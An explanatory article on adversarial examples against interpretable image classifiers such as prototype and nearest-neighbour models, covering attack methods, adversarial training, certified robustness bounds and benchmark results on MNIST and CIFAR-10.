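# Adversarial examples against prototype-based and other interpretable classifiers

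## Interpretable classifiers and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. In images, the change is often too small for a person to notice. Most research on the problem concerns deep neural networks, whose millions of weights have no readable meaning individually. Interpretable classifiers base their decisions on something a person can inspect, such as a stored example, a box-shaped region of the data or a list of named features. People have drawn opposite conclusions about whether this makes a classifier harder or easier to fool, partly because they studied different kinds of failure.

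### Attacks and budgets

A claim about robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what they may change, and by how much. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) represents the last two as a set of allowed changes to each input. This set usually contains every change up to a maximum size, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon).

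The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker with an L-infinity budget may alter every pixel a little. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, so the attacker can change some pixels a lot if the others barely change. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ, regardless of how much. Many published figures are for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, frogs and trucks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. This lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

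Why would eight steps be enough? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an answer that starts from the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the total by ε·m·n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at 8/255 the total moves by about 96 times the average weight, although no single value has moved by more than about 3 percent of its range. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and turned it into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

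x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, which training minimizes. The gradient ∇ₓL shows which direction to change each input value to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the gradient's signs and changes each input value by the maximum allowed amount in one step.

That one step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

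xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The symbol Π stands for a projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point in the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence for their conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better.

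The last part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the target, which often works because networks trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. Transfer is usually the weaker test. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept 46 percent accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64 percent against transferred ones. An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular target classifies inputs. Adaptive attacks matter a good deal for interpretable classifiers, because many of these classify inputs in ways that FGSM and PGD are poorly suited to attack.

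### Ordinary networks and adversarial training

An ordinary deep network has essentially no resistance to a white-box attack at the usual budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences, lists a conventionally trained network that correctly labels 94.78 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, is 0.00 percent against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255.

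Adversarial training is the main remedy. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as one problem nested in another:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the change δ that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over the data (the E) despite that change. A developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and trains the network on the altered images. Larger networks and large quantities of synthetic training images have since raised accuracy on attacked images considerably from the 46 percent reached in 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reached 73.71 percent. Wu, Song and colleagues, in the 2025 conference paper *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reported 74.97 percent, with 95.76 percent on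 unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 adversarially trained models, ranks MeanSparse first at 75.28 percent, although Croce and colleagues list what appears to be the same network at 73.10 percent.

The best accuracy under attack is about 75 percent, on small images with ten possible labels. Some of the remaining 25 percent may be impossible to gain. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* showed people the altered images that its best network had misclassified, and they misclassified many of them too. The attack had probably damaged those images so much that it is no longer fair to call the network's answer wrong.

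### What a person can inspect

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. A nearest-prototype classifier instead stores a few learned points per class, called prototypes. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (Saralajew, Rees and colleagues, 2018) describes the decision as winner-takes-all, meaning that the classifier computes the distance from the input to every prototype and assigns the label of the closest. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) positions its prototypes by gradient descent. If the prototypes lie in the input space, each one is an image or a row of measurements, so a person can see which prototype was closest and how near the next one was. The gap between the two distances (half of it is the hypothesis margin) also gives a certificate, a proof that no change below a given size can alter the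 label. These classifiers are weak on photographs, because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar their content is.

Hyperbox classifiers represent each category with boxes whose sides are parallel to the feature axes. A box is a list of ranges, one for each feature, so a person can read it as a rule and check whether an input falls inside it or how far outside it lies. Fuzzy ARTMAP, for instance, learns its boxes in one pass over the data, and the boxes then compete for each input.

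Many people think of linear models and decision trees when they speak of interpretable models. A linear model has one weight per feature. A decision tree tests one feature at a time (for example, whether a value is above 0.4), and the path from the first test to the answer is a complete account of the decision. Both become hard to read when the features are thousands of pixels, even though every weight and test is still visible.

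Deep prototype networks are designed to keep the prototypes and recover the accuracy. A deep network, the encoder, turns the image into a vector, and the model compares that vector with prototypes in the encoded space. In ProtoPNet and its many descendants, the prototypes stand for parts of images, so the user sees a patch of the new picture beside a patch from a training picture, with a similarity score. The user can inspect the patches and scores, but the encoder that determines what counts as similar is still an ordinary deep network.

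Concept bottleneck models explain predictions with named concepts instead of examples. An encoder feeds a layer that scores human-chosen concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape for birds, and a further layer predicts the class from those scores. A person can read the scores, overwrite one that is plainly wrong, and see whether the label changes. The step from pixels to a concept such as "red wing" is still as opaque as in an ordinary neural network.

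### Two expectations

The hope is that a classifier that decides by visible comparisons will resist manipulation, and that the comparisons will reveal the manipulation when it does not. Saralajew and colleagues credit prototype methods with an "inherent geometrically interpretable robustness". To change the label, an attacker has to move the input some distance, until it is closer to another class's prototype. If the input ends up far from every prototype, the system can decline to answer. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, connect interpretability to robustness, arguing that a model whose answer flips under an imperceptible change cannot be relying on features that people recognise, and so was not interpretable.

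Goodfellow and colleagues produced early evidence for this view by running FGSM on MNIST handwritten digits against a radial basis function network, which scores an input by its distance from learned centres. The network mislabelled 55.4 percent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent, against 60.6 percent on clean digits, so the mistakes were easy to spot. A deep network under the same attack was wrong 89.4 percent of the time, with 97.6 percent confidence. This one-step attack aimed only at the label, and an attacker who also tried to keep the confidence high might have done better. The team also failed to build deeper models with the same property, because every version that resisted attack fitted its training data badly.

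One of two reasons to expect the opposite, that interpretable classifiers are easier to attack, is that their visible structure shows an attacker what to exploit. In a linear model, the signs of the published weights give the best possible L-infinity attack. Goodfellow and colleagues used this attack on a model that distinguished 3s from 7s, and raised its error from 1.6 to 99 percent by changing pixels by up to a quarter of their range. But a white-box attacker on an ordinary network already has the gradients, which are just as useful. Publishing prototypes or weights therefore mainly helps attackers who would otherwise lack access to the model's internals.

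The other form concerns the encoder and seems to apply whatever the attacker knows. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) dispute the robustness of interpretable deep models, which they call "a common belief". Two patches that look alike to a person need not lie close together in the encoded space, and people shown a plausible match tend to accept it. Khan and colleagues, who favour prototypes, concede the point about distances. An unconstrained encoder can turn an arbitrarily small change in the image into a large move in the encoded space, so a guarantee about distances there does not carry over to the image. The two camps therefore disagree less than it seems. Robustness depends heavily on whether the model makes its comparison in the input space and, if it does not, on how far the encoder can stretch small differences.

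### Three questions, and how to read the numbers

Whether an interpretable classifier can be fooled involves three separate questions. The first is whether an attacker can change the label. The second is whether an attacker can change the explanation the model displays, with or without changing the label. The third is whether a person or a program can use the model's structure to notice an attack, or to work out afterwards what went wrong. The radial basis function network did poorly on the first question and rather well on detection. A deep prototype network could in principle keep the same label under attack while the patches it displays change to irrelevant ones.

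The question about labels has been measured the most, but robust accuracy is easy to misread without clean accuracy, the score on unaltered inputs. A program that answers "frog" to every CIFAR-10 image scores 10 percent on both, and no attack can lower its score. Simple interpretable models often start from a low clean score, so comparing how many points each model loses makes them look better than they are. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared the robust networks with conventionally trained ones of the same or a similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.5 on the harder CIFAR-100.

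The strength of the attack matters even more. A network trained only on one-step attacks may resist only those attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), an FGSM-trained network had 84.89 percent clean accuracy and 0.00 percent under AutoAttack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests a network in the L0 setting, where the attacker could change 20 pixels. The network kept 75.7 percent accuracy under a gradient attack adapted to pixel counts, 35.2 percent under a random search, and 34.8 percent under the paper's new attack.

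When a gradient-free search beats a gradient-based attack by such a margin, the likely cause is gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but the local gradient does not point towards them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a defence of this kind. It added noise to each image at several resolutions, collected predictions from several layers of a network, and combined them by an unusual ranking rule. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 61.8 percent. They then built a copy that used a plain average instead of the ranking rule, attacked the copy, and transferred the results to the original, which reduced its accuracy to 32.6 percent. Averaging the gradient over many noisy runs reduced it to 27.5 percent, and using more steps with a different loss reduced it to 11.3 percent.

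This defence had also looked interpretable. An attack towards "cat" with no limit on the size of the change produced cat-like features, which the defence's designers had offered as a sign of robustness. One of them, Stanislav Fort, found that a bug in an earlier version of the evaluation let the attack's changes grow to ten times the budget.

Croce and colleagues try to keep models with masked gradients off their leaderboard by accepting only those that have generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the prediction. Several interpretable classifiers would fail the first condition. A decision tree's output is constant between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. The same is true of a nearest-neighbour classifier that outputs only a label. A good score under PGD is therefore no evidence that such a model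 is robust. Testing its robustness requires an adaptive attack, such as one that directly finds the threshold, or the stored example of another class, that the input could reach with the smallest change.

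## Proofs of how much change a nearest-prototype classifier withstands

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack was poor. A certificate proves that no change within a given budget alters the classification of a given input, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certificates take a lot of computation for most classifiers, but a nearest-prototype classifier that works directly on the input already computes the two distances needed for one.

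### From two distances to a guarantee

Take an input x that the classifier labels correctly. Write d⁺ for its distance to the nearest prototype of the correct class and d⁻ for its distance to the nearest prototype of any other class, so that d⁺ is smaller than d⁻. An attacker now moves the input a distance r, to x′. By the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct route), this can change each distance by at most r:

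distance from x′ to the nearest correct prototype ≤ d⁺ + r

distance from x′ to every wrong prototype ≥ d⁻ − r

The label cannot change while the first quantity stays below the second, which is the case whenever

r < (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

In *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020), Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann proved that no change smaller than the hypothesis margin, (d⁻ − d⁺)/2, can alter the label. Here d⁺ is the distance from the input to the nearest prototype of the correct class, and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. The classifier already measures the distance to every prototype to choose a label, so the certificate requires only one extra subtraction. To certify an input at a budget ε, the program checks whether d⁻ − d⁺ exceeds 2ε.

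Their own proof instead uses the hypothesis margin, which they define as the distance that every prototype could move, in any direction, without changing the label of x. The name comes from learning theory, where a "hypothesis" is a trained classifier. Moving the input one way has the same effect on all the distances as moving every prototype the same amount the opposite way. An attack on the input is therefore a special case of moving the prototypes, so it cannot succeed with a movement smaller than the hypothesis margin. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, later showed that the triangle inequality alone is enough to prove the guarantee, which extends it to distances that do not come from a norm.

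The guarantee is measured in the distance the classifier uses, which can ignore some features, as in matrix LVQ. This variant learns how much each feature should count, and it was easy to fool with attacks measured in ordinary norms.

The bound equals the true distance to the decision boundary for some inputs and falls far below it for others. Suppose the correct prototype is at (0,0) in the plane and the wrong one is at (4,0). With straight-line distance, the decision boundary is the vertical line x = 2. The input (1,0) lies 1 from the correct prototype and 3 from the wrong one, so its margin is (3 − 1)/2 = 1, which is exactly its distance to the boundary. The input (1,3) is also 1 from the boundary, but its distances to the prototypes are about 3.16 and 4.24, so its margin is only 0.54. At (1,30) the margin falls to about 0.07, although the boundary is still 1 away.

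The bound is loose at (1,3) because it allows for an impossible attack. Both inequalities are exact only if the attacker moves directly away from one prototype and directly towards the other. A step to the right does both from (1,0), but no single direction does both from (1,3).

### The distance to the boundary

For a classifier that uses L2 distance, the points equally far from two prototypes form a hyperplane, the many-dimensional version of the line in the example. The distance from a point to a hyperplane has a closed formula. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the two prototypes, it is

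ρ = (d⁻² − d⁺²) / (2 ‖w⁺ − w⁻‖*)

The star denotes the dual of the norm that limits the attacker, which is L2 for an L2 attacker, L1 for an L-infinity attacker, and L-infinity for an L1 attacker. For the input (1,3) this gives (18 − 10)/(2 × 4) = 1, which is correct.

For an L2 attacker the numerator factorises, so ρ equals the hypothesis margin multiplied by (d⁺ + d⁻)/D, where D is the distance between the prototypes. This factor is at least 1, again by the triangle inequality. It is large when the input is much farther from both prototypes than they are from each other. This is often true of images, probably because much of the distance between an image and any prototype comes from details unrelated to the class.

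Earlier work on nearest neighbours had derived the hyperplane formula. Voráček and Hein also accounted for pixel values having to stay between 0 and 1. Because of this limit, the closest point on the hyperplane may not be a possible image, in which case the attacker has to go further. They also computed the exact distance to the boundary when a class has several prototypes, where an image that is closer to a wrong prototype than to one correct prototype may still be closer to another correct one. For each wrong prototype, the exact method finds the image nearest to the original that is at least as close to that prototype as to every correct one. It then keeps the smallest of these distances.

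On MNIST, with 4,000 prototypes and an L2 attacker, the hypothesis margin guaranteed an average distance of 0.39, the hyperplane formula 1.86, and the hyperplane formula with the limit on pixel values 1.96. The exact average was 1.99, so the hypothesis margin proved about a fifth of the actual robustness. Computing the 1.96 bound took 33 seconds for the whole test set of 10,000 digits, while the exact calculation took about half a second per digit.

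Exact distances are practical to compute for only some combinations of norms. The table gives Voráček and Hein's results for inputs with values between 0 and 1. "Polynomial" means the running time grows manageably with problem size. "NP-hard" means no polynomial-time method is known, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

| Distance the classifier uses | L1 attacker | L2 attacker | L-infinity attacker |
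|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| L2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| L-infinity | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The smallest change that alters the prediction is easy to compute for L2 classifiers because their decision boundaries are flat. It is harder to compute for L-infinity classifiers, but solving the problem separately for pairs of one correct and one wrong prototype, then combining the answers, gives a valid lower bound. Each pair takes little more time than reading the two prototypes. For L1 classifiers facing L1 or L2 attackers, even the problem with two prototypes is NP-hard. If the attacker is L1, the hypothesis margin still gives a valid lower bound and takes only one subtraction to compute.

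### Training for a large margin

A certificate is only useful if the margins are large, and GLVQ's training tends to make them so. For each training example it minimises

μ = (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

This value lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the label is correct. The numerator is minus twice the hypothesis margin. Lowering μ pulls the nearest correct prototype towards the example and pushes the nearest wrong one away. The denominator is included because training on the difference alone can be unstable, and it changes how training weighs large margins against small ones.

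Saralajew and colleagues also tried a loss designed for a single perturbation budget ε, max(0, d⁺ − d⁻ + 2ε), which falls to zero once an example is certified at ε. On MNIST, the ordinary GLVQ loss usually gave the better guarantee, even at the budget the other loss was designed for. They recommend continuing to train after clean accuracy levels off, because the margins keep growing.

Robust soft learning vector quantization (RSLVQ) also uses prototypes but, despite its name, has no such guarantee. It converts distances into probabilities with a softmax, as the last layer of a neural network does. Each prototype contributes exp(−d²), and the probability of a class is its prototypes' share of the total. Training raises the probability of the correct class.

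The example in the plane shows one way this can go wrong. If the two prototypes move from (0,0) and (4,0) to (−8,0) and (12,0), the boundary stays where it was, and the input (1,0) is still 1 away from it. But the difference between the squared distances, which determines the probability, rises from 8 to 40, so RSLVQ's loss improves although the classifier is no harder to fool. GLVQ's loss worsens from −0.5 to −0.1 because the denominator has grown and the margin has not.

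RSLVQ made fewer mistakes than GLVQ on clean MNIST digits, 1.70 percent against 3.66 percent, but PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 fooled it on every digit. The comparison is not quite fair, because the GLVQ model measured distance in L-infinity, the same norm as the attack, while RSLVQ used squared L2 distance. In the supplement to their paper, Saralajew and colleagues also compare L2 models under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 change that alters the label. At a budget of 1.58, RSLVQ's error was 84.26 percent and GLVQ's was 32.42 percent. The way the prototypes are trained therefore greatly affects robustness, even when a person could inspect them equally well in both models.

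### Certified results

A certified robust error is an upper limit on the share of test inputs that a model either already gets wrong or could be made to get wrong by an attack within the budget. The table shows GLVQ alongside the methods that Saralajew and colleagues compared it with, for L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Model | MNIST, clean error | MNIST, robust error at most | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, robust error at most |
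|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 3.66% | 20.58% | 59.35% | 79.62% |
| Robust boosted trees | 2.68% | 12.46% | 58.46% | 74.69% |
| Networks, convex relaxation | 14.87% | 43.10% | 71.33% | 78.22% |
| Networks, ReLU stability training | 2.67% | 19.32% | 59.55% | 79.73% |
| Networks, interval bounds | 1.66% | 8.05% | 50.51% | 67.96% |

The trees get their guarantees from their thresholds. The networks in the last row are trained using the whole range of values that each layer could output when the input varies within the budget, and a slower solver then verifies them. On MNIST, GLVQ does reasonably well, but worse than both the trees and the networks. On CIFAR-10, it mislabels 59.35 percent of unaltered photographs and has a guaranteed correct answer for about 20 percent. Random guessing would get 10 percent right.

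The high error on CIFAR-10 arises because pixel distance separates photographs badly, not because the proof is loose. PGD reached an error of 79.54 percent and the certified upper bound was 79.62 percent, so a better proof could have lowered the bound by at most 0.08 percentage points.

Prototype classifiers do as well as other methods when the data has few features and distances are meaningful. Saralajew and colleagues tested GLVQ on three small tabular datasets. On breast cancer data, with seven prototypes per class and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, GLVQ had no clean errors and at most 7.3 percent robust error, while the best trees had 0.7 percent clean error and 6.6 percent robust error. The difference in robust error is one of the 137 test cases. GLVQ's guarantee was slightly worse than the best tree method's on a diabetes dataset and tied for first place on RNA data. The researchers kept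 the best of several training runs, which may make GLVQ look a little better than it is.

Randomized smoothing is the main alternative for L2 attacks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, has a network label each copy, and takes the majority vote. A more one-sided vote proves that the label withstands a larger change, apart from a small chance that the random sample was misleading. "Stability training" in the next table is a version of randomized smoothing that uses a network trained on noisy images. GTLVQ is a version of GLVQ whose prototypes are flat surfaces instead of points, so each prototype covers a range of variations. The last column gives the number of model runs needed to certify one input.

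| Dataset and L2 budget | Model | Clean error | Robust error at most | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | GLVQ | 4.19% | 65.61% | 1 |
| | GTLVQ | 2.92% | 55.32% | 1 |
| | Networks, convex relaxation | 11.88% | 55.47% | at least 749 |
| | Stability training | 1.10% | 31.00% | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GLVQ | 51.41% | 61.90% | 1 |
| | GTLVQ | 40.53% | 55.96% | 1 |
| | Networks, convex relaxation | 38.80% | 48.04% | at least 3,073 |
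| | Stability training | 19.50% | 34.40% | 100 |
| | Randomized smoothing | about 18% | about 27% | 100,100 |

GLVQ certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in the 15 seconds that smoothing needed to certify one. But smoothing gave much stronger guarantees and had a much lower error on unperturbed images, so speed was GLVQ's only clear advantage.

The MNIST figure of 65.61 percent turned out to be very pessimistic. The Carlini-Wagner attack had reached only 32.42 percent on the same model, which left open whether the attack was weak or the proof loose. Voráček and Hein settled this by computing the exact distances. They report accuracy instead of error, as does the rest of this section. The hypothesis margin certified an accuracy of 34.4 percent, but the model's exact robust accuracy was 67.1 percent, so the attack had found nearly all the errors it could have caused.

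They then trained prototypes to maximise the tighter bound, with a cap to keep a few easy digits from dominating the training. The resulting classifier was correct on 97.3 percent of clean digits and provably correct on 73.0 percent at radius 1.58. The best network with a deterministic certificate in their comparison reached 62.8 percent. The prototypes thus had the higher proved accuracy, but the network may be more robust. Attacks left it with 81.9 percent accuracy, so its true robust accuracy lies between 62.8 and 81.9 percent, while the prototypes' 73.0 percent is exact.

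Whether the prototypes beat randomized smoothing depended on the radius. At radius 1.5, a smoothed model with moderate noise had 81.8 percent certified accuracy, and the prototypes had 75.5. At radius 2, that model could not certify any predictions. Another with more noise reached 44.9 percent, and the prototypes reached 56.1. On CIFAR-10, the better training hardly helped. The prototypes had 49.2 percent clean accuracy and 41.9 percent certified accuracy at radius 36/255, compared with 77.4 and 60.7 for the strongest deterministic network in the comparison.

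### Stored examples instead of learned prototypes

The hypothesis-margin bound also applies to a nearest-neighbour classifier, in which every training example serves as a prototype, but the margins can be tiny. In Voráček and Hein's MNIST comparison, plain nearest neighbour had 96.9 percent clean accuracy, slightly more than GLVQ's 95.8 percent. At radius 1.58, nearest neighbour kept 47.3 percent and GLVQ kept 67.1 percent.

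Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied what happens as the training set grows. They consider two classes and a classifier that takes a vote among the k nearest examples. Their first theorem concerns places where the classes overlap, so that an input there could have either label with some probability. If k stays fixed while the number of examples n goes to infinity, the distance an attacker needs to move such an input shrinks to zero. (The theorem also assumes that the data have a density and that the label probabilities vary smoothly.)

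With enough data, even a very small neighbourhood of the input contains many separate clusters of k examples. Each cluster has a fixed chance of being labelled all 1 and a fixed chance of being labelled all 0, so among many clusters, one of each kind is almost certain to occur. The attacker only has to move the input to the one that gives the wrong answer.

This can happen to quite an accurate classifier. If the best possible classifier errs on 5 percent of inputs, the single-nearest-neighbour rule approaches about 90 percent accuracy but has no robustness wherever the labels are uncertain. Nearest neighbours are robust in the interior of regions where only one label occurs, so the weakness comes from memorising noisy labels, not from deciding by distance. MNIST has few noisy labels, so the theorem probably explains only part of nearest neighbour's poor performance there.

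The second theorem shows that a large enough vote removes the problem. Let d be the number of features. If k grows at least as fast as √(d · n · log n), the region where the vote is robust approaches the region where the best possible classifier is robust. The idea is that with so many voters, the proportion of labels is close to its expected value around every point at once, so the attacker can't find a point where chance has skewed the vote.

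This value of k is impractically large. MNIST has 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, which gives a k of roughly 22,700, ignoring the constants in the theorem. There are only about 6,000 examples of each digit, so most of the k nearest neighbors would be images of other digits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether k has to grow so fast.

Their practical alternative is to prune the training set. They keep examples whose labels confidently agree with those of their neighbours, remove others until no two examples with different labels lie within a chosen distance of each other, and then classify by the single nearest neighbour. Under a white-box attack that moves an input straight towards the nearest example of the other class, the pruned classifier did better than the ordinary one at every attack size on a synthetic dataset with two features and a shellfish dataset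 with seven. On MNIST 1s and 7s, with 1,000 training images of each, it did slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones. GLVQ reduces the influence of unusual examples further, since a few hundred learned prototypes per class cannot represent them all.

### Certified networks in 2025 and 2026

Networks have since acquired the cheap certificates that set prototypes apart in 2020. The reason is that the hypothesis margin is a case of a more general rule. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The distance to a fixed prototype has a constant of 1, so the gap between two such distances can close by at most 2 for every unit the input moves, and dividing the gap by 2 gives the guarantee. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks built in this way, give the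 corresponding formula. If a network's class scores have a known constant L in the L2 norm, its certificate is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

One run of the network gives both scores. It is hard to make the Lipschitz constant L small and known without severely weakening the network. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a valid L, but for an ordinary network it is so large that the certificates are useless. Designers therefore use layers that cannot increase distances, often with orthogonal weight matrices, which only rotate or reflect their input.

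Lipschitz networks used to be small, mostly with at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger helped little. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which earlier Lipschitz networks did poorly. They improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percent at an L2 radius of 1, and also report the best results on CIFAR-10. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification* had said its prototypes would probably struggle on ImageNet unless someone first engineered suitable features.

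The situation is similar for the L-infinity norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still tests at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so the perturbation budgets behind the 2020 figures remain in use. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods "the unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

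*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading methods against L2 attackers. Smoothing still takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) use 10,000 noisy copies per certificate, and each copy goes through a 50-million-parameter denoising network and an 87-million-parameter classifier. But smoothing no longer requires a large machine, since *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) certified CIFAR-10 images on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

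Prototype classifiers probably no longer lead at large radii on MNIST either. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) lists established smoothing methods with certified accuracy of up to 83 percent at L2 radius 1.5 and 48 percent at radius 2, where Voráček and Hein's prototypes are still ahead with 56.1 percent. But *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0 percent at radius 1.25 and an average certified radius of 2.886, compared with the prototypes' exact average of 1.99. The two averages come from different papers and may not be strictly comparable, but the gap is wide.

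*Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) treats the vectors a pretrained network produces as a mixture of roughly Gaussian clusters, which are somewhat like prototypes, and derives robustness certificates from them. On CIFAR-10, its method did better than every method in a 2023 survey at L2 radii from 0.25 to 1. On ImageNet, only methods that remove noise with diffusion models did better, and it ran 9 to 12 times faster than those.

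### Correct labels and other kinds of change

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that when a model is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate proves that it will stay wrong for nearby inputs. The usual summary figure counts only inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, but a user who sees a single certified prediction cannot tell whether it is correct. The CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 59.35 percent of clean inputs, so a user has reason to doubt the label first.

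The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring change. It can be converted to another norm, but the converted guarantee understates how much change the model withstands. If an attacker may change each of MNIST's 784 pixels by 0.1, the total L2 change can reach 2.8, far beyond most L2 margins. Saralajew and colleagues found that, at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, the converted guarantee covered under 3 percent of digits for their L2-trained GLVQ model, although the model still classified more than 81 percent correctly under PGD. Voráček and Hein's exact method proved 80.9 percent for the same model, so most of the gap came from the conversion. At a budget of 0.3, the model itself was weak. PGD reduced its accuracy to about 10 percent, even though its proven accuracy is 67.1 percent against an L2 change of 1.58.

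A proof can cover several norms at once. Voráček and Hein's MNIST classifier was provably correct on 85.8 percent of digits under any small change with an L1 norm up to 1, an L2 norm up to 0.3 or an L-infinity norm up to 0.1. A network trained specifically for this was provably correct on 79.2 percent.

The other response is to measure change in a way closer to human perception. LPIPS is a learned distance that passes two images through a fixed neural network and compares the activations in several layers. It agrees with people's judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. Voráček and Hein trained prototypes in the space of those activations on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy rose to 80.3 percent, from 49.2 percent with pixel distance, and certified accuracy at their LPIPS budget was 40.5 percent. An adversarially trained network from earlier work had 71.6 percent accuracy on clean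 images and 9.8 percent under an actual attack. The prototypes' true accuracy under attack may be well above 40.5 percent, because the proof also allows for activations that no image can produce and the best attack reduced accuracy only to 70.3 percent.

But when Voráček and Hein attacked the same classifier by changing pixels, its accuracy fell to 49 percent at an L-infinity budget of 1/255, 23 percent at 2/255, and zero at 8/255. The proof was sound, but it covered only small changes to the activations. Small pixel changes can cause large changes in the activations, a problem Khan and colleagues warn about for encoders in general.

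## Attack experiments on prototypes and stored examples

A proof gives a lower bound on the size of change needed to fool a classifier, and a successful attack gives an upper bound by finding a change that works. Attacks also allow comparisons with networks that have no useful robustness proof. But some early attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers were poor at finding small changes, and the weakest made a classifier look about three times as robust as it was.

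### Five models on MNIST

In *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues (2019) ran nine attacks on two networks and three prototype models. One network was a plain four-layer convolutional network. The other was the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The prototype models were GLVQ, tangent LVQ (GTLVQ) and matrix LVQ. GTLVQ's prototypes are flat surfaces instead of points, and matrix LVQ learns how to weight and mix the features before it measures distance. Each prototype model had about a million parameters, so the number of prototypes per class differed between models.

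Five of the attacks use gradients: FGSM, its L2 version, two iterative methods closely related to PGD, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. The other four use only the model's output. Two of these blur the image or add noise. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model gets wrong and moves it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The pointwise attack adds black and white specks until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can.

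For each test image, the team kept the smallest change that any attack found in a given norm. The table shows the percentage of all 10,000 test digits that each model still classified correctly at three budgets.

| Model | Clean | L2, 1.5 | L-infinity, 0.3 | L0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99 | 50 | 0 | 73 |
| Adversarially trained network | 99 | 52 | 93 | 1 |
| GLVQ, 128 prototypes per class | 95 | 68 | 5 | 79 |
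| Tangent LVQ, 10 per class | 97 | 77 | 4 | 85 |
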